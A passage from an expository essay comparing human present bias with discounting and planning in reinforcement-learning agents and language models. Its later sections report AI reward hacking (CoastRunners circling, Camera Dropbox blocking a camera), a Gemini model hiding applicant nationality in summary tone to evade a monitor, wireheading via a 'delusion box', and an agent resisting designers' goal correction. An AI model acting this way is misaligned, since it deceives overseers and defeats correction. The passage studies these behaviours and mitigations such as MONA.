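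Participants also wanted 4 to 12 percent fewer tasks when they answered just after working than just before. This is projection bias, the tendency to assume that one will feel in the future much as one does now, as hungry people seemed to do in the Amsterdam snack experiment. This error is separate from underestimating β.

People seem to see present bias more clearly in others than in themselves. In *Asymmetric Naïveté*, Fedyk (2025) estimated a β of 0.82 for participants in an online work experiment. They put other participants' β at 0.87 and their own at 1.03, which means they expected no present bias in themselves. In a setting like this, the payday borrower's sister might make a better forecast than the borrower from the same six months of history. Participants with a wider gap between the two beliefs were also more optimistic about their own enjoyment of the task and free time relative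 to others'.

A newer experiment, reported in *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money* (Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), found more self-knowledge. It ran sessions on three consecutive days. Participants chose about 14 percent fewer tasks for the same day than for a later one, and predicted a difference of about 10 percent. The estimates of β for effort range from 0.70 to 0.79, while participants' predictions imply 0.80 to 0.88. About three quarters of them correctly predicted the direction of their own bias.

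I would not rely heavily on the exact share, because the main sample had 80 people and the gap between the actual and expected β is not statistically significant. The design also differs from the earlier ones in how far ahead people had to predict, which matters because it is easier to predict how one will feel tomorrow than next week. Cerrone and colleagues also estimated present bias separately for effort and for money, whereas Augenblick and Rabin, like Fedyk, assumed that people have the same bias about both.

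### Borrowers who know they will be back

The payday study by Allcott and colleagues covered 1,205 customers at 41 shops in Indiana, where a typical two-week loan costs $15 in interest for every $100 borrowed. On average, customers predicted their future borrowing almost accurately, but accuracy varied with experience. Those who had taken three or fewer loans from the lender in the previous six months underestimated their chance of borrowing again by 20 percentage points, while those with four or more were right on average. Before releasing the result, Allcott and colleagues asked 103 economists, regulators and other specialists to predict it. These specialists expected the average borrower to be 30 percentage points too optimistic.

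Experienced borrowers' forecasts were more accurate than newcomers' mainly because they expected to borrow more. They did not borrow much less than the newcomers, so whatever they had learned about themselves had mostly changed their expectations rather than their borrowing.

However, the survey included only people who had taken out a loan within the past month, so the comparison misses customers who realized after a few loans that they would probably keep borrowing, and stopped. Some people probably do respond this way. Allcott and colleagues cite an experiment by Bertrand and Morse in which borrowers who received information about fees and the likelihood of repeat borrowing went on to borrow less. It isn't clear which of the two kinds of information made the difference.

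Borrowing again may also be the best choice for someone whose car has broken down. To find out whether borrowers wanted to borrow less than they expected to, Allcott and colleagues offered them a choice between a sure sum and $100 that they would get only if they took no payday loan for eight weeks. On average, borrowers expected the $100 incentive to lower their chance of borrowing from 70 to 50 percent.

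A borrower who trusts her later choices should value an offer of $100 for staying out of debt at about $40. In 30 percent of cases, she would have stayed out of debt anyway and gets the $100 without changing what she does, which adds $30. In another 20 percent, the offer leads her to give up a loan she would otherwise have taken. If the value of that loan to her is spread evenly between $0 and $100, her average gain in these cases is $50, which adds $10. In the remaining half of cases, she borrows and gets nothing from the offer.

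Borrowers valued the offer at $52. The extra $12 suggests that they saw some benefit in being pushed to borrow less. It probably understates that benefit, because they were risk-averse and would pay only $42 for an even chance of winning $100. More than half also said they would "very much" like extra motivation to avoid payday debt. The average borrower therefore looks much like O'Donoghue and Rabin's sophisticated agent.

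The borrowers' self-knowledge was of little help outside the familiar situation. They expected the incentive to lower borrowing by 20 points, but it lowered it by about 4, and experienced borrowers were worse than newcomers at predicting its effect. Forgetting may explain part of this, since recipients claimed only 44 percent of the $100 gift cards. A borrower can predict her next loan from her past ones, but to predict how she will respond to something new, she needs to know why she borrows, which her past loans don't show.

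The table sets these estimates side by side. The last column divides the bias people expected in themselves by the bias they showed.

| Setting | Actual β | β people expected | Share of bias foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online work: Fedyk | 0.82 | 1.03 | None |
| Transcription: Augenblick and Rabin | 0.83 | About 0.97 to 0.98 | 9 to 18 percent |
| Gym visits: Carrera and colleagues | 0.55 | 0.86 | About 30 percent |
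| Transcription over three days: Cerrone and colleagues | 0.70 to 0.79 | 0.80 to 0.88 | About 57 to 67 percent |
| Payday loans: Allcott and colleagues | 0.74 to 0.83 | 0.76 to 0.87 | About 76 to 92 percent |

Foresight rises steadily down the table, but β does not. Five averages from different people, tasks and estimation methods can't establish that the two are unrelated, but nothing in them suggests that people who see their bias clearly have less of it. The payday borrowers had more chances to learn than any other group in the table, with real money at stake and quick feedback, and Allcott and colleagues attribute their accuracy to this.

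### Phone users who predict a habit and ignore it

People get even more practice with phone use than with borrowing. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults for *Digital Addiction* and recorded the time they spent on web browsers and five social media and video apps. Participants who received no intervention underestimated their use over the coming weeks by about 6 minutes a day, or 4 percent.

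Allcott and colleagues gave a random group of participants the option of setting daily time limits for each app. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, so in most cases participants could not lift one when tempted. They got no reward for setting limits, yet 78 percent set limits that restricted their use and still had them in the final weeks. Having the option reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over twelve weeks. People without the option also knew roughly how much they would use their phones, but they carried on as before. The reduction came from the limits, although people who saw no problem in their habits would have been unlikely to set any.

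A second random group earned $2.50 for each hour they cut from their phone use over three weeks. They used their phones 56 minutes less a day while the payments lasted and 19 minutes less a day in the three weeks afterwards, so phone use appears to be habit-forming. Participants had predicted this lasting effect quite accurately.

Participants also learned about the payments three weeks before the payments began. Someone who knows that using her phone today will make her want it more next month, when using it will cost her money, should start cutting down at once. Participants hardly cut down, and their early response was about 12 percent of what Allcott and colleagues' model predicts for people who take the habit fully into account, and may have been zero. They could give the right forecast in a survey, but it had little influence on what they did that evening. Aristotle's distinction between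 having knowledge and using it fits this result better than a forecasting error does.

### Who signs up to be bound

Economists often treat demand for a commitment device as proof that a person knows about her self-control problem, because nobody with consistent preferences would pay to lose an option. Carrera and colleagues argue that this inference is unreliable in practice, and their gym experiment provides good evidence for that.

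In one experiment, gym members chose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went to the gym at least 12 times in four weeks. The second option can't pay more than the first, so its only attraction is the push to exercise. Forty-nine percent chose it. The share was 64 percent when the threshold was 8 visits and 32 percent when it was 16. Members randomly assigned the 12-visit contract made about 3.5 more visits on average over the four weeks.

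Carrera and colleagues also offered the reverse contract, which paid $80 only to members who went to the gym fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27 and 34 percent accepted. About half of those who took a contract to exercise more also took one to exercise less, though no single self-control problem could justify both.

Random error in how people value the contracts can explain this. Suppose a contract is worth −$10 to everybody, because illness or a business trip might cost them the $80. If everyone valued it correctly, nobody would sign. But if people's valuations are off by a random amount with a standard deviation of $20, about 31 percent will value the contract above zero and sign it. Errors in the other direction change nothing, since those people were not going to sign anyway. The same errors would lead some people to sign the opposite contract, and people who are especially prone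 to them would tend to sign both.

Before asking for forecasts or offering contracts, Carrera and colleagues showed a random group of members their own past attendance and told them, truthfully, that members of this gym tended to overestimate how often they would go. In an earlier round, information about past visits alone had barely changed members' forecasts. When the warning about overestimation was added, the β that members expected of themselves fell from 0.86 to 0.78, closer to the actual 0.55. These members also took up fewer contracts to exercise more, the opposite of what we would expect if commitment were a sign of self-knowledge.

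A likely reason is that a person who is only partly aware of her self-control problem overestimates how much a contract will help. She knows she skips the gym, believes that risking $80 will get her there, and signs. A person who understands herself better can see that she might skip it anyway and lose the $80. The payday borrowers made the same kind of mistake about their $100 incentive. Judged by their long-run preferences, people who took the contracts lost an average of $8 to $19, depending on the threshold. Carrera and colleagues estimate that paying every member a little per visit would produce the same extra exercise more efficiently.

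Even self-aware people may not want commitment. Payday borrowers who wanted more motivation to stay out of debt still tended to think that a legal limit on repeat borrowing would be bad for them, presumably because they might need a loan in an emergency. Studies also disagree about whether people with greater measured time inconsistency are more likely to take up commitment. *Working over Time* found a positive relationship, while Carrera and colleagues list other studies that found weak or negative ones. Among data-entry workers studied by Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan, the positive relationship appeared only after the workers had tried commitment contracts repeatedly.

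The phone limits are better evidence of self-awareness. Participants kept them for weeks, and those who used them more also scored higher on other measures of perceived self-control problems. A badly chosen limit did little harm because the participant could change it for the next day, whereas a gym member who misjudged herself lost $80. Allcott and colleagues caution that their surveys walked people through setting the limits, and that offering the feature alone would probably have had a smaller effect.

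### Picturing one's future self

The psychologist Hal Hershfield has argued that people neglect their future selves because those selves feel like strangers, so a vivid encounter with an older self might make people more patient when a forecast doesn't. In *Increasing Saving Behavior Through Age-Progressed Renderings of the Future Self* (2011), he and his colleagues had students look into a virtual mirror that showed either their present face or one aged to about seventy. The students then divided an imaginary $1,000 between several uses. Those who saw their aged face put $172 into retirement saving, compared with $80 for the others.

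Random assignment makes this causal evidence, but the sample was small, the money was hypothetical, and students who had just seen themselves at seventy could have guessed the purpose of the next question. A field experiment by Robalino, Fishbane, Goldstein and Hershfield (2023), with nearly 50,000 bank customers in Mexico, is a harder test. Customers who could view an aged picture of themselves were somewhat more likely to pay into their pensions, but few people in either group paid in anything. The effect seems real but much smaller than the laboratory result suggests.

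A person can have ordinary patience without being able to imagine the future. Kwan, Craver and colleagues (2012), in *Future Decision-Making Without Episodic Mental Time Travel*, tested K.C., whose brain injury had left him unable to recall events from his life or imagine future ones. When he chose between smaller sums now and larger ones later, he discounted the delayed money at a rate within the normal range, and about as consistently as other people. He could not say what he would do with the money or why he had chosen to wait for it.

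K.C. still understood what a month was and that more money is better than less, which may be all that such questions require. His case doesn't rule out that imagining the future makes people more patient if they can do it. Later experiments gave conflicting results on whether prompting amnesic patients to think of a personal future event makes them more patient. Kwan and colleagues reported in 2015 that it could, while Palombo, Keane and Verfaellie found no such benefit in the same year. All of these tests used money, which is a poor measure of present bias for the reasons given earlier, so they don't show how K.C. would have responded to an immediate temptation, such as a chocolate cake in front of him.

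### Intelligence and waiting

Intelligence might make people more patient even if self-knowledge doesn't. *Delay Discounting and Intelligence* (Shamosh and Gray, 2008) combined 24 studies and found a correlation of −0.23 between intelligence and discounting. More intelligent people were more patient on average, but this accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation between people. Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2010) found a similar pattern among roughly 1,000 German adults, even after allowing for education, income and difficulty in borrowing.

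Part of the correlation between patience and intelligence may come from the questions used to measure patience. Someone who is good at arithmetic will notice that getting $110 next month instead of $100 today beats any savings account, and may wait for that reason even if she is impatient about other things. The mistakes people made with Enke and colleagues' shrinking payments also suggest that arithmetic affects the answers. With real delays, such mistakes would make a person who struggles with the arithmetic look too impatient over short delays and too patient over long ones. The delays a study uses could therefore affect the correlation it finds.

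Most of these studies also measured how steeply people discount on a single occasion. This measure is closer to steady impatience than to present bias, so even a strong correlation would not show that intelligent people keep their plans.

Studies that compare species can test patience without money or arithmetic. In *The Evolutionary Origins of Human Patience*, Rosati, Stevens and colleagues (2007) let chimpanzees and human adults choose between two pieces of food immediately and six pieces after two minutes. The chimpanzees waited in 72 percent of trials and the humans in 19 percent. Humans were more willing to wait when the reward was money.

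The people could buy a snack on the way home and had other things to do with two minutes, so the result doesn't show that chimpanzees are the more patient species. But humans can describe and predict themselves far better than chimpanzees can, and that ability did not make them wait on this task.

### Cause and correlation

Much of this evidence concerns the middle level of self-model, the prediction of one's own behaviour, and most of it compares forecasts with actions without changing either. Carrera and colleagues changed the forecasts at random, but they report the effect on demand for contracts, which is only an indirect measure of patience.

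| Evidence | Part of the self-model | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Work experiments: Augenblick and Rabin, Fedyk, Cerrone and colleagues | Prediction of one's own choices | Measures the gap between forecast and choice, not the effect of closing it |
| Experienced payday borrowers: Allcott and colleagues | Prediction of one's own borrowing | Correlation between experience and accuracy |
| Information for gym members: Carrera and colleagues | Prediction of one's own attendance | Cause: better awareness reduced demand for contracts |
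| Phone limits: Allcott and colleagues | Prediction, already nearly accurate | Cause: the option to set limits reduced use |
| Aged faces: Hershfield and colleagues | Self-concept, extended to one's later self | Cause, for imaginary saving; a small effect in the field |
| K.C.: Kwan and colleagues | Imagining one's own future | A single case of normal discounting without it |
| Intelligence: Shamosh and Gray | None | Correlation |
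| Chimpanzees and humans: Rosati and colleagues | None measured directly | Comparison between species |

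## Short-horizon reward exploitation in agents that plan

In reinforcement learning the designer sets the discount factor, whereas researchers who study people have to infer how steeply someone discounts the future. An experimenter can therefore change only the discount factor and see whether the agent stops acting short-sightedly. Sometimes it does, but in other cases a longer horizon makes the behaviour worse because the agent pursues a badly chosen reward or relies on a faulty model of its environment.

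### What γ does to an agent

A reinforcement-learning agent chooses the action with the highest expected sum of rewards, discounted by γ. If every reward were 1, this sum would be 1/(1 − γ), which researchers call the effective horizon. It is 5 steps at γ = 0.8, 10 steps at 0.9 and 100 steps at 0.99. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, but less and less. Since γ is the same for every step, a low γ makes the agent impatient but not present-biased. At γ = 0 the agent considers only the next reward.

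Some agents calculate these values by planning with a learned model of their environment, often called a world model. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of MuZero, which applies Monte Carlo tree search to its model. The search follows possible actions and their predicted results for a number of steps, estimates how good the resulting positions are, and returns most often to the branches that look promising. Model-free agents rely on stored values instead, like the habit system in Daw, Niv and Dayan's account of the brain.

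### A loop and a finish line

Suppose an agent must choose between two paths and can't turn back. One leads into a loop that pays 1 per step forever. The other leads to a finish line that pays 100 once, after 20 steps. With a discount factor of γ, the loop is worth 1/(1 − γ) to the agent, and finishing is worth 100γ²⁰.

| γ | Value of the loop | Value of finishing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 1.2 | Loops |
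| 0.9 | 10 | 12.2 | Finishes |
| 0.99 | 100 | 81.8 | Loops |

The agent finishes only if γ lies between about 0.885 and 0.987. Below that range, it chooses the loop because it discounts the distant prize too heavily. At γ = 0.8, the prize keeps only about 1 percent of its weight, and a moderately longer horizon would make the agent finish. Above the range, the agent gives the prize most of its weight but still prefers the loop, because the reward function makes endless circling worth more. A longer horizon strengthens this preference. At γ = 0.999, the loop is worth 1,000 and finishing is worth 98.

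A designer who wants the agent to finish therefore needs to know why it is circling. At γ = 0.99, a prize of about 123 would be enough. At γ = 0.8, the prize would have to be about 434, and raising γ to 0.9 would be simpler.

Whether the agent is acting against its own interests depends on how long the run lasts. If the run ends after 60 steps, the loop yields a total reward of 60 and finishing yields 100, so an agent with γ = 0.8 that chooses the loop gets 40 less than it could have. An agent with γ = 0.99 that accounts for the time limit values the loop at only about 45, so it finishes. If the run lasts 1,000 steps, the loop yields 1,000, and the agent with γ = 0.99 is right to choose it given its reward, even though the designer wanted it to finish.

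By the distinction used for the salesperson's doubtful contract, the agent with γ = 0.8 is consistently impatient, while the agent with γ = 0.99 correctly optimizes a badly specified reward. Both agents could correctly predict that they will go round the loop forever, but the prediction would not change either agent's choice.

### The boat that went in circles

The best-known loop of this kind comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The designers wanted the boat to finish the race quickly. According to DeepMind (2020), they also rewarded the agent for hitting green blocks along the track, and the agent learned to circle, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) presented the case as a misspecified reward, which fits the bottom row of the table better than the top one. The extra reward made circling the best policy, so a perfect planner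 would have circled too.

Reward shaping means rewarding an agent for progress toward a goal. Designers use it because an agent that gets a reward only at the end may take a very long time to find it. But shaping is easy to get wrong. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, mention a robot that gets a reward for moving forward and avoiding obstacles. Its designers want it to explore, but it can get just as much reward by turning in circles.

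DeepMind notes that reward shaping can change the best policy unless it is "potential-based". Potential-based shaping assigns each position s a number Φ(s) and adds a reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′. Suppose Φ is 0 at A and 10 at B, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Moving from A to B adds a reward of 9. Moving back adds −10, which is discounted to −9 because it comes one step later, so the loop adds nothing in total. In general, the intermediate terms cancel, so shaping adds the same total to every endless path from the same starting point and doesn't change how the agent ranks its options.

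Potential-based shaping prevents the designer from adding a new flaw to the reward, but it doesn't fix flaws in the original. Language models now exploit their scoring rules in much more varied ways than the boat that circled a lagoon did.

### When planning short is right

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that an agent that has learned its world model from limited data can make better choices with a shorter planning horizon. Designers often shorten the horizon for a different reason, to save computation, and expect the agent's choices to get somewhat worse.

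Jiang and colleagues distinguished two discount factors that people usually treat as one. The evaluation factor is part of the problem and determines the agent's score, while the planning factor is the one the agent uses to work out what to do. The researchers generated 1,000 random problems with ten states, two actions and an evaluation factor of 0.99. For each problem, the agent estimated a model from 5 to 50 short sequences of random actions, then found the best policy for that model under various planning factors. The researchers scored each policy in the real problem. The best planning factor rose as the agent got more data, but averaged no more than about 0.65.

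Jiang and colleagues' explanation is overfitting, which means mistaking accidents in a small sample for real patterns. At γ = 0 the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward in each state, so errors in its model of what happens next don't affect its choice. As γ rises, more policies could be best, depending on where the actions lead. With ten states and two actions there are 1,024 policies, and they prove that for a high enough γ at least 256 of them could be best. An agent that picks from so many policies on little evidence will often pick one that looks good only in its model.

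They also derive an upper limit on the agent's loss. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this limit is

[1/(1 − γₑ) − 1/(1 − γ)] + 2e/(1 − γ)²,

where γₑ is the evaluation factor, γ the planning factor and e a measure of sampling error that shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. The part in square brackets is the price of ignoring distant rewards, and the rest is the price of trusting the model. With γₑ = 0.99, planning at 0.9 costs up to 90 in ignored rewards and multiplies the sampling error by 200. Planning at 0.99 ignores nothing but multiplies the error by 20,000. The limit is very loose, since no policy can lose more than 100 here, but it explains why the best horizon grows with the data.

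Even an agent with a perfect model may do better with a short horizon if it can't search the model thoroughly. Jiang and colleagues tested this on a standard planning problem called RockSample. Before each move, the agent simulated 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 possible futures, up to some maximum depth. An intermediate depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations. In Gabaix and Laibson's model, an agent who can imagine only some features of a distant event also looks further ahead when she has more computing capacity. In both cases, some apparent impatience is a sensible response to ignorance about the future, and it should decrease as the agent becomes able to predict more.

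The short-sightedness fades only if somebody adjusts the horizon. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, no fixed planning factor worked best for every amount of data. Choosing the factor by cross-validation, which tests each candidate on data held back from learning, came close to the best fixed choice each time. When the model is accurate and the agent can plan with it fully, a short horizon can't improve the agent's decisions and may make them worse. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari examine how much worse, which depends on the structure of the rewards and the environment.

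### How far an agent can trust its own model

An agent that plans with a flawed model may find a policy that appears to work only because of the flaw. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if there are two policies, A and B, such that A is better than B according to the model but worse in reality.

This is almost unavoidable. If an agent can choose any mixture of actions in each state, then there is some pair of policies where switching from one to the other raises value in the model but lowers it in reality, unless the model ranks all policies exactly as reality does or treats them all as equally good. This also holds if the agent considers only policies that are close to the best, because a small change in policy can raise the value in the model and lower the real value wherever the two don't change in the same direction. An agent with γ = 0 is exempt,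 because where its actions lead makes no difference to it.

Many of these reversals are too small to matter, so the paper also asks how far ahead an agent can plan without a serious one. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next state, for any state and action. Let ε be the disagreement that the designer will tolerate, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Then no pair of policies can differ by more than ε in the model and by more than ε the other way in reality, as long as the effective horizon is at most

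H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

If the model misplaces at most 1 percent of the probability and the designer tolerates a disagreement of 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps, which allows a γ of about 0.91. To plan safely for 101 steps, with a γ of about 0.99, the agent needs a model that misplaces at most 0.01 percent. Planning roughly ten times as far requires a model a hundred times as accurate. These are worst-case guarantees for environments with finitely many states, and an agent that plans beyond the safe horizon may still do well in a particular environment.

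The boat in CoastRunners got plenty of the reward it was pursuing, but an agent that exploits its own model's errors expects reward it never receives, so it fails by its own standard. Knowing where its model is unreliable would help the agent avoid this planning error, but a clear view of its own goals would not. The method in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) gives an agent some of this knowledge by learning how much the model's errors accumulate around each state. It then sets a separate planning horizon for each state. In experiments, agents that used the method learned more efficiently than agents that planned without it or didn't plan at all.

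### A plan fifty steps long

An agent can also act too soon even when it has the right reward and has learned to plan. The best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push may leave a box stuck and the level unsolvable.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a small network using a design from Guez and colleagues (2019). The agent lost 0.1 points for each step, gained 1 for each box it put on a target, lost 1 for each box it took off a target, and gained 10 for completing the level. It had no built-in world model or planning procedure.

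To show that the agent had a plan, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from a network's internal state. For each square of the board, the probe predicted which direction a box would next move from that square. It correctly predicted at least 90 percent of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Taufeeque and colleagues also edited the agent's internal state until the probe read a different direction. The agent then pushed the box in the new direction in 49 percent of cases on average. In many of the failures, the new push would have got a box stuck. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the success rate rose to 82.5 percent. The agent therefore has a plan that affects what it does.

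Yet the agent sometimes acts before its plan is ready. Taufeeque and colleagues gave it "thinking steps" at the start of a level, when the board stayed the same and its moves had no effect. Six of these steps raised its success rate by 4.7%. On the levels it solved only with this extra time, it otherwise pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early, and that box could block the rest.

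This points to a planning error, although it looks like giving in to temptation because the first box gives a reward of 1 immediately and the 10 for completing the level comes much later. Thinking steps changed the agent's choice without changing the rewards or γ. They only give the agent time to compute, and during that time the plan decoded by the probe becomes longer and more accurate.

The agent partly corrects for this by itself. On some levels it walks in a circle without touching any box, usually within the first few steps, even though each step reduces its reward by 0.1. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent's plans were worse than usual when it began to circle and improved faster while it circled. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start removed about three quarters of these early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps,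 the agent went on to make the same moves for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60 percent of levels. Although its circles resemble the boat's, the Sokoban agent is accepting a small loss now for a better result later.

There are limits to what extra thinking time can achieve. The researchers adapted the network to boards larger than those it had trained on and tested it on simple but very long zigzag corridors. It solved those up to 15 by 15 but failed on anything larger, no matter how many thinking steps it was given.

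How the agent arrives at its plan is less certain. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that it compares complete plans and picks the one with the highest value, but they have low confidence in this. Bush and colleagues studied another agent of the same design and observed it building paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, then dropping an appealing route when an obstacle was in the way. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) identifies part of the mechanism. Some of the network's weights extend a planned path square by square. When the path reaches an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so a different path can form.

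The plan is a forecast of the agent's own moves, so it is a thin kind of self-model. But these experiments don't demonstrate a self-concept. None tested whether the agent represents what it is or what it values, and none suggests that it registers an early push as a lapse. A system with a long plan that affects its actions can therefore still act short-sightedly, without any conflict between what it does and what it would say about itself.

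### Agents that can change what they see or want

So far the agents have had to earn their reward in the environment, but a capable agent might find it easier to interfere with the reward signal. Ring and Orseau study this with a hypothetical "delusion box", which lets an agent rewrite its own inputs before they reach it. Their agents are ideal reasoners with unlimited computing power, so poor reasoning can't explain why any of them would use the box.

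A reinforcement-learning agent uses the box to show itself the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let p be the probability it gives to the box being real, and r the average reward it could earn without using the box if the box is real. Using the box is worth at least p per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most pr + (1 − p), even if the agent assumes it would get the full reward in a world without the box. The agent will therefore use the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. For example, an agent that could earn half the maximum without the box will use it by the time it is more than two-thirds sure the box is real.

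An agent built to reach a particular goal can also use the box to show itself the observations that count as success. In Ring and Orseau's model, this agent halves the value of success for each step of delay. If the box can produce the right observations in 3 steps and the real work takes 10, the agent will use the box even if it estimates only a 1 percent chance that the box works. An agent built to predict its inputs uses the box to make them predictable. Of the four types in the paper, only an agent built to learn about its environment leaves the box mostly alone, because it learns little from observations it has written itself.

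Ring and Orseau compare the reinforcement-learning agent to a human drug user, except that the agent can still reason and receive information about the world. The agent need not be short-sighted. In a simplified case where the environment can alter the agent's code, the best policy for an agent with a delusion box is the same as for an agent whose only aim is to survive, because it has to protect itself to keep collecting the false reward. An agent that plans further ahead has more future reward to protect.

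An agent might also rewrite its goal instead of its inputs. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets rewards for winning. A bug lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it does so depends on which utility function it uses to judge the future and whether it foresees how the change would affect its play.

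Suppose γ is 0.9. The agent now earns 0.6 per move on average, but would earn only 0.1 if it no longer had a reason to play well. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three types of agent, which would value the options as follows.

| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects its later moves to come from | Keeping its goal | Rewriting its goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Its present policy | 6 | 10 |
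| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | The policy it will have then | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal and then has no reason to win at chess. Everitt and colleagues point out that correctly predicting its later behaviour would not stop the agent from making this change, because it judges that behaviour by the new utility function, which rates every outcome as good.

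Self-prediction would protect the ignorant agent, however. This agent is indifferent between the two options because it doesn't realise that rewriting its goal would change how it plays, so it could ruin itself by accident. If it learned to foresee this effect, it would become the realistic agent and leave its goal alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts with the best policy makes only harmless changes to itself.

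The realistic agent will resist its designers if they try to correct a badly specified goal, and it may remove its own tendency to explore, since exploring usually lowers the reward it expects. The proof also doesn't cover tampering with inputs, so an agent that would never rewrite its utility function might still alter the chess program to report a win after every game, which amounts to building a delusion box.

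### Keeping the horizon short on purpose

If long horizons give agents a reason to tamper, a designer might deliberately shorten the horizon and supply the foresight another way. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method that does this, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. During training, γ is 0, so the agent learns to take whichever action has the highest immediate reward. But this reward includes approval from an overseer, who estimates how useful the action will be later.

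At the fork between the loop and the finish line, a purely myopic agent would enter the loop, since that gives a reward of 1 immediately and the other path gives nothing yet. If the overseer looks ahead and adds 5 for each step towards the finish line, the agent heads there instead. It then behaves as if it were looking ahead, although it still considers only its immediate reward.

MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent needs at least two steps to get the high score. Ordinary reinforcement learning passes credit for the final reward back to the step that prepared the exploit. MONA doesn't, so training gives the agent no incentive to set up an exploit, even if the agent knows how and the overseer couldn't detect it.

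Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three settings. In the simplest, Camera Dropbox, an agent on a small grid is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each step, so it can nearly double its reward by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in. The agent learned to do this with ordinary training but not with MONA.

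The other two settings used versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming task and then code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but so simple that bad code could pass. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but wrote code that did better on independent ones.

In the remaining setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor that looked for mentions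 of nationality detected almost nothing. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the ordinarily trained model's performance dropped sharply, while the MONA model's stayed about the same.

The Camera Dropbox experiment also varied the horizon. With perfect approval, the agent did the task properly with a horizon of only one step, and became more likely to block the camera as the horizon grew. With noisy approval, it failed at very short horizons, did the task at intermediate ones and cheated at long ones. In the loop example, too, the agent behaves well only at intermediate horizons. An agent that plans further ahead gets better both at doing the task and at exploiting the task's flaws, and the exploit may need only a few more steps than the task does.

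In MONA, the approval must not depend on what happens after the action. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval of each loan summary on how well a frozen copy of the decision-maker did with it, the model soon learned to pass on the applicant's nationality again. MONA also does not prevent single-step exploits. A model can still write code that recognises the expected tests and returns the stored answers, or flatter the person who rates it.

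Approval also limits the agent to plans that the overseer can recognize as good. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned that move. Farquhar and colleagues therefore don't recommend the method for current systems and see it as preparation for much more capable ones.

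*GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) gives some idea of how much short-horizon training can hurt performance on an ordinary task, in this case clicking through simulated app screens to reach a target screen. It compares a model graded on each click against a prepared route with one rewarded only for reaching the right screen. When the target was two clicks away, the model graded on each click succeeded on 60 percent of first attempts, compared with 53 percent for the other model. At seven clicks, the rates were 0.8 percent and 2.9 percent. The reward rules also differed, so the difference in horizon may not explain the whole gap.

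It is also unclear how well MONA works when the approval comes from an imperfect learned judge. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) tested this with simple classifiers as overseers, and the agents never blocked the camera. But the agents may not have learned enough to cheat, because they trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and the classifiers may have been too weak to train them well.

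## Patience and temptation in language models

A trained language model has no discount factor for dollars and months that researchers could look up, so they have to infer its patience from its choices, as they do with people. Questions about money have the same weaknesses for models as for people, with the added problem that the model neither receives the money nor waits for it.

### Whose money, and who waits

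Researchers usually measure a model's patience by offering it a fixed sum now or a larger sum later, and raising the later sum until the model chooses it. If a model chooses $100 today over $104 in a year, but chooses $106 in a year over $100 today, its annual discount rate is about 5 percent. Repeating this with other delays gives a discount curve. A model may answer the same question differently on different runs, or favour whichever option comes first, so researchers repeat each question and swap the order of the options.

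Whose choice it is affects what a model's answers show about its patience. A model asked for its own preference has no living expenses, so its answer mostly reflects what training taught it about such choices. A model choosing for a user should consider the interest the user could earn elsewhere. A model giving advice can recommend patience without having to be patient itself. In a game, the model's early moves affect its later ones, so short-sighted play lowers its score, but a bad move may come from poor planning rather than impatience.

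In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) had 16 models choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. For each model, they looked for the annual interest rate that best matched its choices. They also calculated a reliability score, which is 1 if the choices fit a single rate perfectly. The table shows seven of the models, with each developer's older models first.

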